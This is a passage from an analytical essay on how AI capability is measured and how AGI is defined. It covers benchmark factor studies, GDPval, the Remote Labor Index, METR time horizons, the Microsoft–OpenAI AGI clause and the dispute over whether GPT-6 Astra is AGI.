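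Another problem is that the models aren't independent. Many entries on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies or combinations of a few original models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 people would. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model explained about 9 percent of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing near-duplicates, and their results barely changed, which suggests that copies weren't distorting them. But different companies also train their models on much the same internet text, using similar methods, and removing near-duplicates doesn't correct for that.

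Developers also know which benchmarks matter to customers and work to improve on all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, but they have the money and the motive to improve them all at once. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models equally good at advanced mathematics.

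If scores on a benchmark of an unusual ability rose without anyone having trained for it, that could help distinguish these possibilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measures creativity, comes close to such a test. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.77 with a general index of knowledge, reasoning and coding. This makes it less likely that the common dimension reflects only the ability to answer exam questions correctly. But people also use chatbots for creative writing, so developers may have worked on creativity as well.

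Even without special effort by developers, correlations between tests need not come from one ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated skills. Suppose there are 100 such skills and each test draws on a random 75 of them. Two tests will share about 56 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.75. This is close to the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found across AI models, even though the example involves no general ability.

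Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Their tests couldn't have settled the question because they included no pictures and no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

### Whether a test means the same thing for a machine

Using a test to compare models with people raises a separate problem. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if equally able members of both groups can expect the same score. An English vocabulary test isn't an invariant measure of verbal ability for native speakers and recent immigrants, because an immigrant with equal verbal ability will score lower.

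Psychologists usually check for invariance in stages. First, the same tests should cluster together in both groups. Next, a given increase in ability should raise scores by the same amount in both. Finally, members with equal ability should get equal scores, whichever group they belong to. If a test fails at the last stage, it may still rank members within each group correctly, but comparing the groups' scores will be misleading.

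None of the factor studies also gave its tests to people, so there is no direct check of invariance. There are signs that invariance may fail at the first stage. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, as a measure of reasoning. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with a test they classed as reading, but at only 0.45 with one of the other reasoning tests. Abilities may cluster differently in machines than in people, or HellaSwag may just be a poor test of reasoning.

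Clearer evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, where the kinds of question that people found easier tended to be harder for models. No single order of difficulty fits both, so a model and a person with the same total score may have very different abilities. A result such as "better than 80 percent of adults" would correctly describe performance on that test, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model compares with those adults on other tasks.

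Invariance can also fail between two models. If one was trained on the test questions, it will score higher than an equally able model that wasn't, and a general factor based on those scores will partly measure exposure to the tests.

### Rating the tasks

One way around these problems is to measure the tasks before measuring the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes 18 fixed scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. On each scale, a question gets a level from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could meet each level as could meet the one below it.

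The version that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026 covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o rated every question on every scale. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs. But GPT-4o couldn't solve many of the questions it rated (it answered only 34 percent correctly on one benchmark of olympiad mathematics), so its ratings of the hardest questions may be less reliable.

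To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. This number doesn't depend on other models' results, whereas adding models or benchmarks can change both a factor analysis and the ECI.

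Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives a simple prediction of whether the model will succeed. If a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Its strength in the third doesn't help. Strengths offset weaknesses much less under this method than in a total score, and which weaknesses matter depends on the task.

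It can also explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 91 percent on one set of mathematical problems and 13 percent on another, although their designers said both tested mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions in the first set required levels 0 to 2, while those in the second required about 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored 59 percent on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, which required less reasoning but more scientific knowledge.

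The ratings cast doubt on many benchmarks' construct validity. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but it distinguished mainly between levels of attention, because its questions require finding details in a long patient record. By the researchers' criteria, no benchmark both covered a good range of the abilities it claimed to measure and avoided testing others. Those criteria use fixed cutoffs, so a borderline benchmark might pass if the cutoffs were slightly different.

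The profiles of 15 models also show that models can improve in more than one way. Larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* had suggested the same division, but based on correlations among four models.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by training a separate program for each model to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The program's only inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and how easy the answer was to guess. The first result in the table is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random estimates would do this 50 percent of the time. The second result is the average gap between the predicted and actual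 success rates.

| What the program had to predict | Pairs in the right order | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

A model's average score can't rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, because it gives every question the same chance of success. It can match the overall success rate, but only on familiar tasks. A stronger baseline was a Llama model that the researchers retrained to predict success from the text of the questions. It ranked questions from familiar tasks as well as the demand ratings did, and questions from new tasks slightly worse, at 79 percent. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls the demand ratings' advantage in ranking marginal, but finds a much larger one in the accuracy of the probabilities.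 Outside the tasks used for training, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 2.2 points with the demand ratings and 7.5 with Llama. Accurate probabilities matter to someone who wants to give a model only the jobs it has a 95 percent chance of doing correctly.

The program's predictions are weakest on material unlike the original set, which is where users need them most. On new benchmarks, it ordered one pair in four incorrectly. It was also less accurate for small models than for large ones. On familiar tasks, it ordered 88 percent of pairs correctly for GPT-4o but only 78 percent for one of the oldest models.

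The tests also covered a narrow range of work. Every question was in text and had a definite answer that a computer could check, so the results don't cover vision or projects that take days. None of the 15 models is newer than January 2025, and few questions reached level 5. Today's best models would probably succeed on so many of the questions that their abilities would be hard to estimate without writing more difficult ones, which the scales can in principle accommodate.

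Some failures may be impossible to predict even with better questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models often failed one version of a question and solved three others with the same logic and difficulty. All four versions would get nearly the same demand ratings, so the program would give them nearly the same chance of success. It might correctly estimate that a model would get three of the four right, but it couldn't identify which one the model would miss.

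## AGI defined by economically valuable work

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI used the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's definition, this one concerns capability. Little paid work consists of answering exam questions with definite answers, the kind that Zhou and colleagues rated.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2025) paraphrased the Charter's definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, which leaves out physical work and lets a system qualify by only matching people. The principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). People still usually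 quote the Charter's wording.

### What the words leave open

There is no agreed threshold for how often a person may step in before a system counts as an assistant rather than as *highly autonomous*. The term must allow some human involvement, since human employees also take instructions and have their work checked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore cut the agents' successes on these tasks by more than half.

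*Outperform* could refer to quality, speed, cost or some combination. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the definition to require that you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. That preference depends on price. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That may be worth paying for a large team of agents, but a system that cost this much to replace one bookkeeper would not outperform the bookkeeper by Todd's standard, because an employer would still prefer to hire the human.

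*Most* needs a unit. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an AI outperforms them at everything except physical work.

| Work | Workers | Pay per worker | Does the AI outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, cleaning and building | 55 | $30,000 | No |
| Office administration | 25 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Law and engineering | 20 | $120,000 | Yes |

Suppose an AI outperforms only the 45 percent of workers whose jobs aren't physical, and those workers receive 70 percent of all pay. Under the OpenAI Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work", the AI is an AGI if "most" is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by number of workers. If physical work is excluded, the AI outperforms all the remaining workers and is an AGI by either measure. The Charter doesn't mention physical work, and including it would make a large difference because robots still fail at most household tasks.

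An AI with uneven abilities can outperform people at most tasks well before it can take over most jobs, so it also matters whether a definition counts tasks or whole jobs. If every job consisted of ten different tasks, and an AI outperformed people at 90 percent of all tasks, with its failures scattered at random, it would outperform them at every task in only about 35 percent of jobs (0.9 to the tenth power).

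Defining AGI by economically valuable work gives a reason to weight some tasks more than others, which other definitions lack. Wages are a natural weight, but they exclude unpaid work such as raising one's own children, and they change as machines make some tasks cheap. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Modern self-driving farm machinery would outperform people at much of the valuable work of that time, but nobody calls it AGI. A definition fixed to today's work could similarly be met too early, while the threshold for one that is always updated to current work could move as fast as AI advances.

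The definition does not set a minimum level of ability for every kind of work. A system could be useless at 49 percent of valuable work and still qualify if it were better than people at the other 51 percent. Counting the tests on which system A scored above 80 similarly left out how low its other scores were.

### GDPval: comparing finished work

To measure progress on work of this kind, OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real professional tasks. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those that mostly involve working at a computer. Choosing occupations by pay makes explicit how different kinds of work are weighted, though each chosen occupation then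 has the same number of tasks.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI has released 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

A second professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

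Counting ties along with wins slightly inflates these scores. Two equally good workers who tied in a tenth of their comparisons would each score 55 percent, so a model must score above 50 percent to match the experts. Graders also disagreed with each other, and two who compared the same pair of products agreed only 71 percent of the time. They based some of their preferences on appearance, where Claude did especially well, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Persuasive writing had similarly misled the graders in the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

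Every comparison also counts equally, however serious the mistake, so a report with ugly charts and a report with a dangerous medical error each count as one loss. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders to rate how bad GPT-5's losing products were, the graders classed a small share as catastrophic. An employer would want that figure alongside the score, because a few catastrophic mistakes can cancel out the savings from many good reports.

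The work would usually need checking, so the saving depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and the expert has to start over whenever that version isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds 40 percent of the time, the expert spends an average of 5.2 hours per task (1 + 0.6 × 7). At 80 percent, the average falls to 2.4 hours. Even a system that usually loses to experts can therefore save them time, but as a tool rather than the highly autonomous system in OpenAI's definition.

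### The Remote Labor Index: finished freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collects 240 paid projects from freelancers, in fields such as product animation, architectural drawing, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $630.

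An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, a product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Many failures were crude ones, such as corrupted files, missing parts and videos that stopped after a few seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

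That is a sixteenfold rise in little more than a year, so any argument based on the 2.5 percent figure is obsolete. But the best system still fails to match the freelancer in nearly three out of five projects. Under Todd's reading of the Charter, a client should keep hiring people for the whole set unless they know which two-fifths of the projects the system can do, in which case using it for those would save a great deal of money.

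The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the value of the projects that agents completed acceptably. For Manus, this was only a little over 1 percent of the total value, about half its automation rate, because its successes were concentrated in the cheaper jobs. The index also excludes projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, so a high score would be weak evidence that an agent could do jobs that consist largely of dealing with people.

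### METR's time horizon

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both report a percentage that depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) tried to find a more meaningful unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a system's *50 percent time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that would take a person two hours.

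The original set contained 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from decisions that take a few seconds to research projects that take a full day or more. METR timed people with relevant expertise, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and estimated the length of tasks that nobody had been timed on. It then ran each AI system on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

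$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\,b}}$$

Here t is the time people take to do a task, h is the system's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent, whatever b is. h and b are the values that best fit the system's results.

Two systems with the same horizon can differ a good deal in reliability. Both of these have a horizon of four hours:

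| Time the task takes a person | Shallow curve (b = 0.5) | Steep curve (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% |

The system with the steep curve succeeds four times out of five on one-hour tasks, while the other is that reliable only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. METR therefore also publishes an 80 percent horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, cites the estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR put the same model's 80 percent horizon at only 27 minutes. Few employers would accept a 50 percent success rate, so the 80 percent horizon is often more relevant.

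Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. If the trend continued and also held for real software work, AI could do many tasks that take people a month within five years. Patwardhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores on GDPval were rising roughly in a straight line. The two findings are compatible, because GDPval scores are percentages and can't keep doubling the way the horizon can.

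*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents succeed less often on longer tasks simply because an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. If so, an agent's chance of success would halve each time the task length increased by its 50 percent horizon, and its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate is 27 minutes, so a constant risk of failure can't fully explain that model's results.

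Jaggedness probably accounts for some of the difference. The same paper notes that AI systems fail at some tasks that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning. If a model nearly always fails certain short tasks, its overall success rate on short tasks will be mediocre even if it rarely fails the others.

### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to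 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results more accurately than METR's.

This complicates the trend of steady doubling, because a small improvement would have carried a model across the flat region and made progress look rapid there. The flat region can't explain the later increases in the horizon, because they occurred beyond 30 minutes.

A more immediate problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a system succeeds on nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR added longer tasks, but its estimate that month for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, still had a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting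 harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". By November, METR itself reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also "getting harder to measure".

Building longer tasks is slow and expensive, since timing a month-long task requires paying skilled people for a month. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating human times from how hard AI models find a task, after calibrating the estimates on tasks with known times. This depends on a stable relationship between how hard a task is for models and how long it takes people. Jagged abilities depart from that relationship, so the method is likely to be least accurate on the tasks where AI is most unlike people.

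The human times also depend on who does the work. *BRIDGE* notes that METR's participants knew the general field but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues found that such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of some of METR's own software to fix the same problems. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to roughly 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced employee's time.

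Finally, the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that can be graded automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart, implying that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart can't support that conclusion without evidence that the trend is similar in other work and in messier conditions. Kwa and colleagues made their forecast conditional on their results carrying over to real software tasks.

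### Why the measures disagree about one system

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, went through all three tests within a few months.

| Measure | Length of tasks for a person | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Won or tied 38.8% of comparisons |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | 1.7% of projects acceptable |
| METR | Seconds to more than a day | 50% success at 2 hours 17 minutes |

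Task length alone can't explain these results. A METR curve with GPT-5's horizon and b = 1 would predict a success rate of about 25 percent on a seven-hour task and 17 percent on an 11.5-hour task. GPT-5 did much better than this on GDPval, but its success rate on the freelance projects was about a tenth of the prediction. A shallower curve would fit GDPval, but it would also raise the prediction for the freelance projects, which is already too high.

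Much of the gap comes from differences in the kinds of work tested. GDPval's tasks mainly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a model trained on text. Freelance projects often require animation, three-dimensional design or audio, so they expose the weaknesses in perception found throughout *Humanity's First Exam*. METR's tasks lean toward code, one of the easily checked subjects in which models are strongest. The three sets sample different parts of the world's work, so their results can differ without any set being wrong.

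GDPval's requests also specify what the product should contain and include the files needed to make it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they had more context and worse when they had to work out for themselves what was relevant. In many jobs, finding out what the boss or client wants is a large part of the work, and a test with complete requests doesn't measure that part.

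The benchmarks also differ in what counts as success. A METR task typically counts as a success if the program passes the task's checks, even if a colleague would find the code hard to maintain. In GDPval, a model can win with flawed work if the expert's version is worse. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a client would accept the whole project, so an excellent animation in an unreadable file receives no credit.

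The all-or-nothing standard is hardest to meet on long jobs. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish only 37 percent of such projects, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time will finish 90 percent. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore greatly raise the automation rate, which may partly explain the jump from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes would also finish more projects, and Kwa and colleagues name the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main causes of longer time horizons.

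### Uneven success within one occupation

Differences between occupations might be tolerable for OpenAI's definition, since it requires only most work. But ability is also uneven within a single job. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed AI research tasks at the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the figures:

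| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run means checking whether a new model is learning properly and spotting faults. Serving code has to answer huge numbers of requests quickly on expensive hardware and fit into a large existing system.

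The 54-point gap between these two kinds of work is much wider than the 11-point gap between the two lengths of task in October. Task length could still explain some of the wider gap if serving code tends to involve bigger jobs. Even so, a single time horizon for "AI research" would be a poor guide for a manager deciding what to delegate. An average success rate would be little better, because it depends on the mix of tasks. With identical agents, a team that split its tasks evenly between the two kinds would see a success rate of 52 percent, and a team that did nine monitoring tasks for each coding task would see 74 percent. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete both unaided only about 20 percent of the time.

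These figures don't show whether the agents outperform OpenAI's researchers, because there is no human baseline and people also abandon tasks or get them wrong. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably favored ones they thought an agent could do. As they become more confident in the agents, they will probably delegate harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improve. The doubling since March is therefore more likely to understate progress than to overstate it.

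### The AGI clause

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. Microsoft got commercial rights to some of the most advanced AI in the world, and OpenAI got the money and computing power to build it, but Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI if OpenAI achieved it.

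For OpenAI, the clause was both a safeguard against a single company controlling a technology meant to benefit everyone and a bargaining tool. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it might declare this too early.

The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract as large as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that a confidential 2023 agreement between the two companies used a more concrete one. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

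This threshold is a total over time, not an annual profit, and it depends on a system's *ability* to generate the money. Someone would have had to forecast what the system could earn, which left more room for argument than counting money already earned. The sum came from limits on how much early investors could make, not from any measure of intelligence. If they had invested less, the threshold would have been lower and the same system would have qualified as AGI sooner.

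The companies signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025. As OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. The panel's verdict still mattered a great deal:

- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
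- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 regardless, and would include models built after AGI.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI's new for-profit corporation, a stake then worth about $135 billion, so it stood to profit from an AGI even if it lost some rights as a customer.

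A panel removed the obvious conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end its own payments by announcing that it had achieved AGI, but it didn't settle what the panel should look for. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they have not published that definition. The experts would also have faced the ambiguities in this dispute, such as how to treat a system that could do most research tasks but failed at ordinary office work.

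Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to its agreement with Microsoft that removed most of the reason to ask whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, however far its technology advances, but the total now has a cap. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

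*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft at 20 percent. In May, The Information reported a $38 billion cap on these payments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. Because the payments now end at a fixed date or a fixed sum, they don't depend on whether a model is an AGI.

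Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, considers the "until AGI" condition gone. They are right about the revenue share and the exclusive license. But the April announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the rights to confidential research, so it is less clear whether anything in the contract still depends on AGI. Neither company appears to have announced a further amendment by early December 2026.

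Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). This is Microsoft's revenue, not OpenAI's profit, so it can't be compared with the old $100 billion threshold. It does show that two companies can earn a lot from a technology while disagreeing with much of the field about what to call it.

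### Is money the right test?

Hendrycks and colleagues object that even an iPhone can earn billions, and this is a sound objection to the $100 billion profit threshold. Profit depends on competition, patents and regulation as well as on what a system can do. A system that only designed profitable drugs might meet the threshold, while one that could do any office job might fall short if rivals offered an equally good system at a tenth of the price.

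The objection is much weaker against the Charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, not just earn money, and no phone does that. A large collection of narrow programs, each built for one occupation, is a harder case for the Charter. Together they might outperform people at most of today's work, and the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural. But like the factory system trained on each job separately, the collection would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's definition once a new kind of job appeared.

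The best reason for defining AGI by work is that governments, companies and workers need to anticipate AI's effects. Todd argues that AI with narrower abilities than people's remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like additional workers. This could then lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control of their future. A good measure of the work AI can do might help forecast such outcomes, for which a score for working memory is not much use.

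But this argument supports measuring work more than it supports setting the threshold at "most" of it. Todd notes that AI able to automate AI research could speed up everything else before it could do most other jobs. He also cites Helen Toner's view that AI's abilities will stay uneven long into the period when it transforms society. For a forecaster, the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided may matter more than whether they outperform the median worker in 51 percent of the economy.

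A measure of capability also can't by itself predict what happens to jobs. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that 41 percent of freelancers have lost work to it. Clients have to learn what it can do, trust it with their files, and decide how to handle the projects it gets wrong. If animation gets cheaper, they may also order more of it.

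## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. About four months earlier, it and Microsoft had amended their contract so that little money still depended on the word AGI. At a briefing for reporters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be the model that marked AGI's arrival, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived." Neither defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed.

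### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's other remarks were more guarded than his closing line. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays an account in The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI.

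Brockman was even vaguer about which model he meant. Thompson (2026) interviewed him before the launch for *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to 卜's summary in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, Brockman expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. AGI Society quotes him as saying in the same interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." His claim about the three models is hard to refute, because if Astra falls short, its successor may still qualify.

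Huang sounded more certain but made even fewer claims that could be checked. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang attributed Astra's achievement to training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. This was at least the third time he had announced AGI. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and then pointed out that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. His September post didn't mention the billion-dollar company.

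Both men had products to sell. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and Huang's post credited its chips with making AGI possible. OpenAI was launching a paid product in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google updated theirs. The amended contract had removed one motive for declaring AGI, but not the ordinary motive of impressing customers and investors. TechRadar adds that the arrival of AGI would seem to justify the enormous sums already spent on data centers. These motives don't make the claims false, but they are a good reason to want independent evidence.

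Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, described to Roytburg a way to check such claims without defining AGI. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for every point of extra growth. Some AI executives talk about growth of 10 percent or more, which would mean real rates near 10 percent. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centers, but Astra's release barely moved them. This is good evidence that investors didn't expect an economic upheaval, but weaker evidence about Astra itself, because investors can be wrong and a system might match people at most mental work for years before growth picked up.

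### Old tests and a ten-task bet

A week after the launch, AGI Society, an organization of AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with tests that people have proposed since 1950. OpenAI reported nothing close to some of these tests, such as the Wozniak coffee test, which requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. Astra can probably hold a conversation as well as its predecessors, but this is inferred from the earlier models rather than measured in Astra.

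Astra's scores on newer benchmarks vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Without human baselines, these scores can't establish that Astra's abilities are uneven, because people might also find AutomationBench harder than OSWorld.

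Another difficulty is deciding which system to credit. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could verify. The discovery therefore doesn't show that Astra can solve such problems, though converting the proof is a different and still impressive skill. The discovery is more relevant to Brockman's belief that *OpenAI* has reached AGI, and the company's Charter does define AGI in terms of "systems", but customers who buy access to Astra don't get the internal model.

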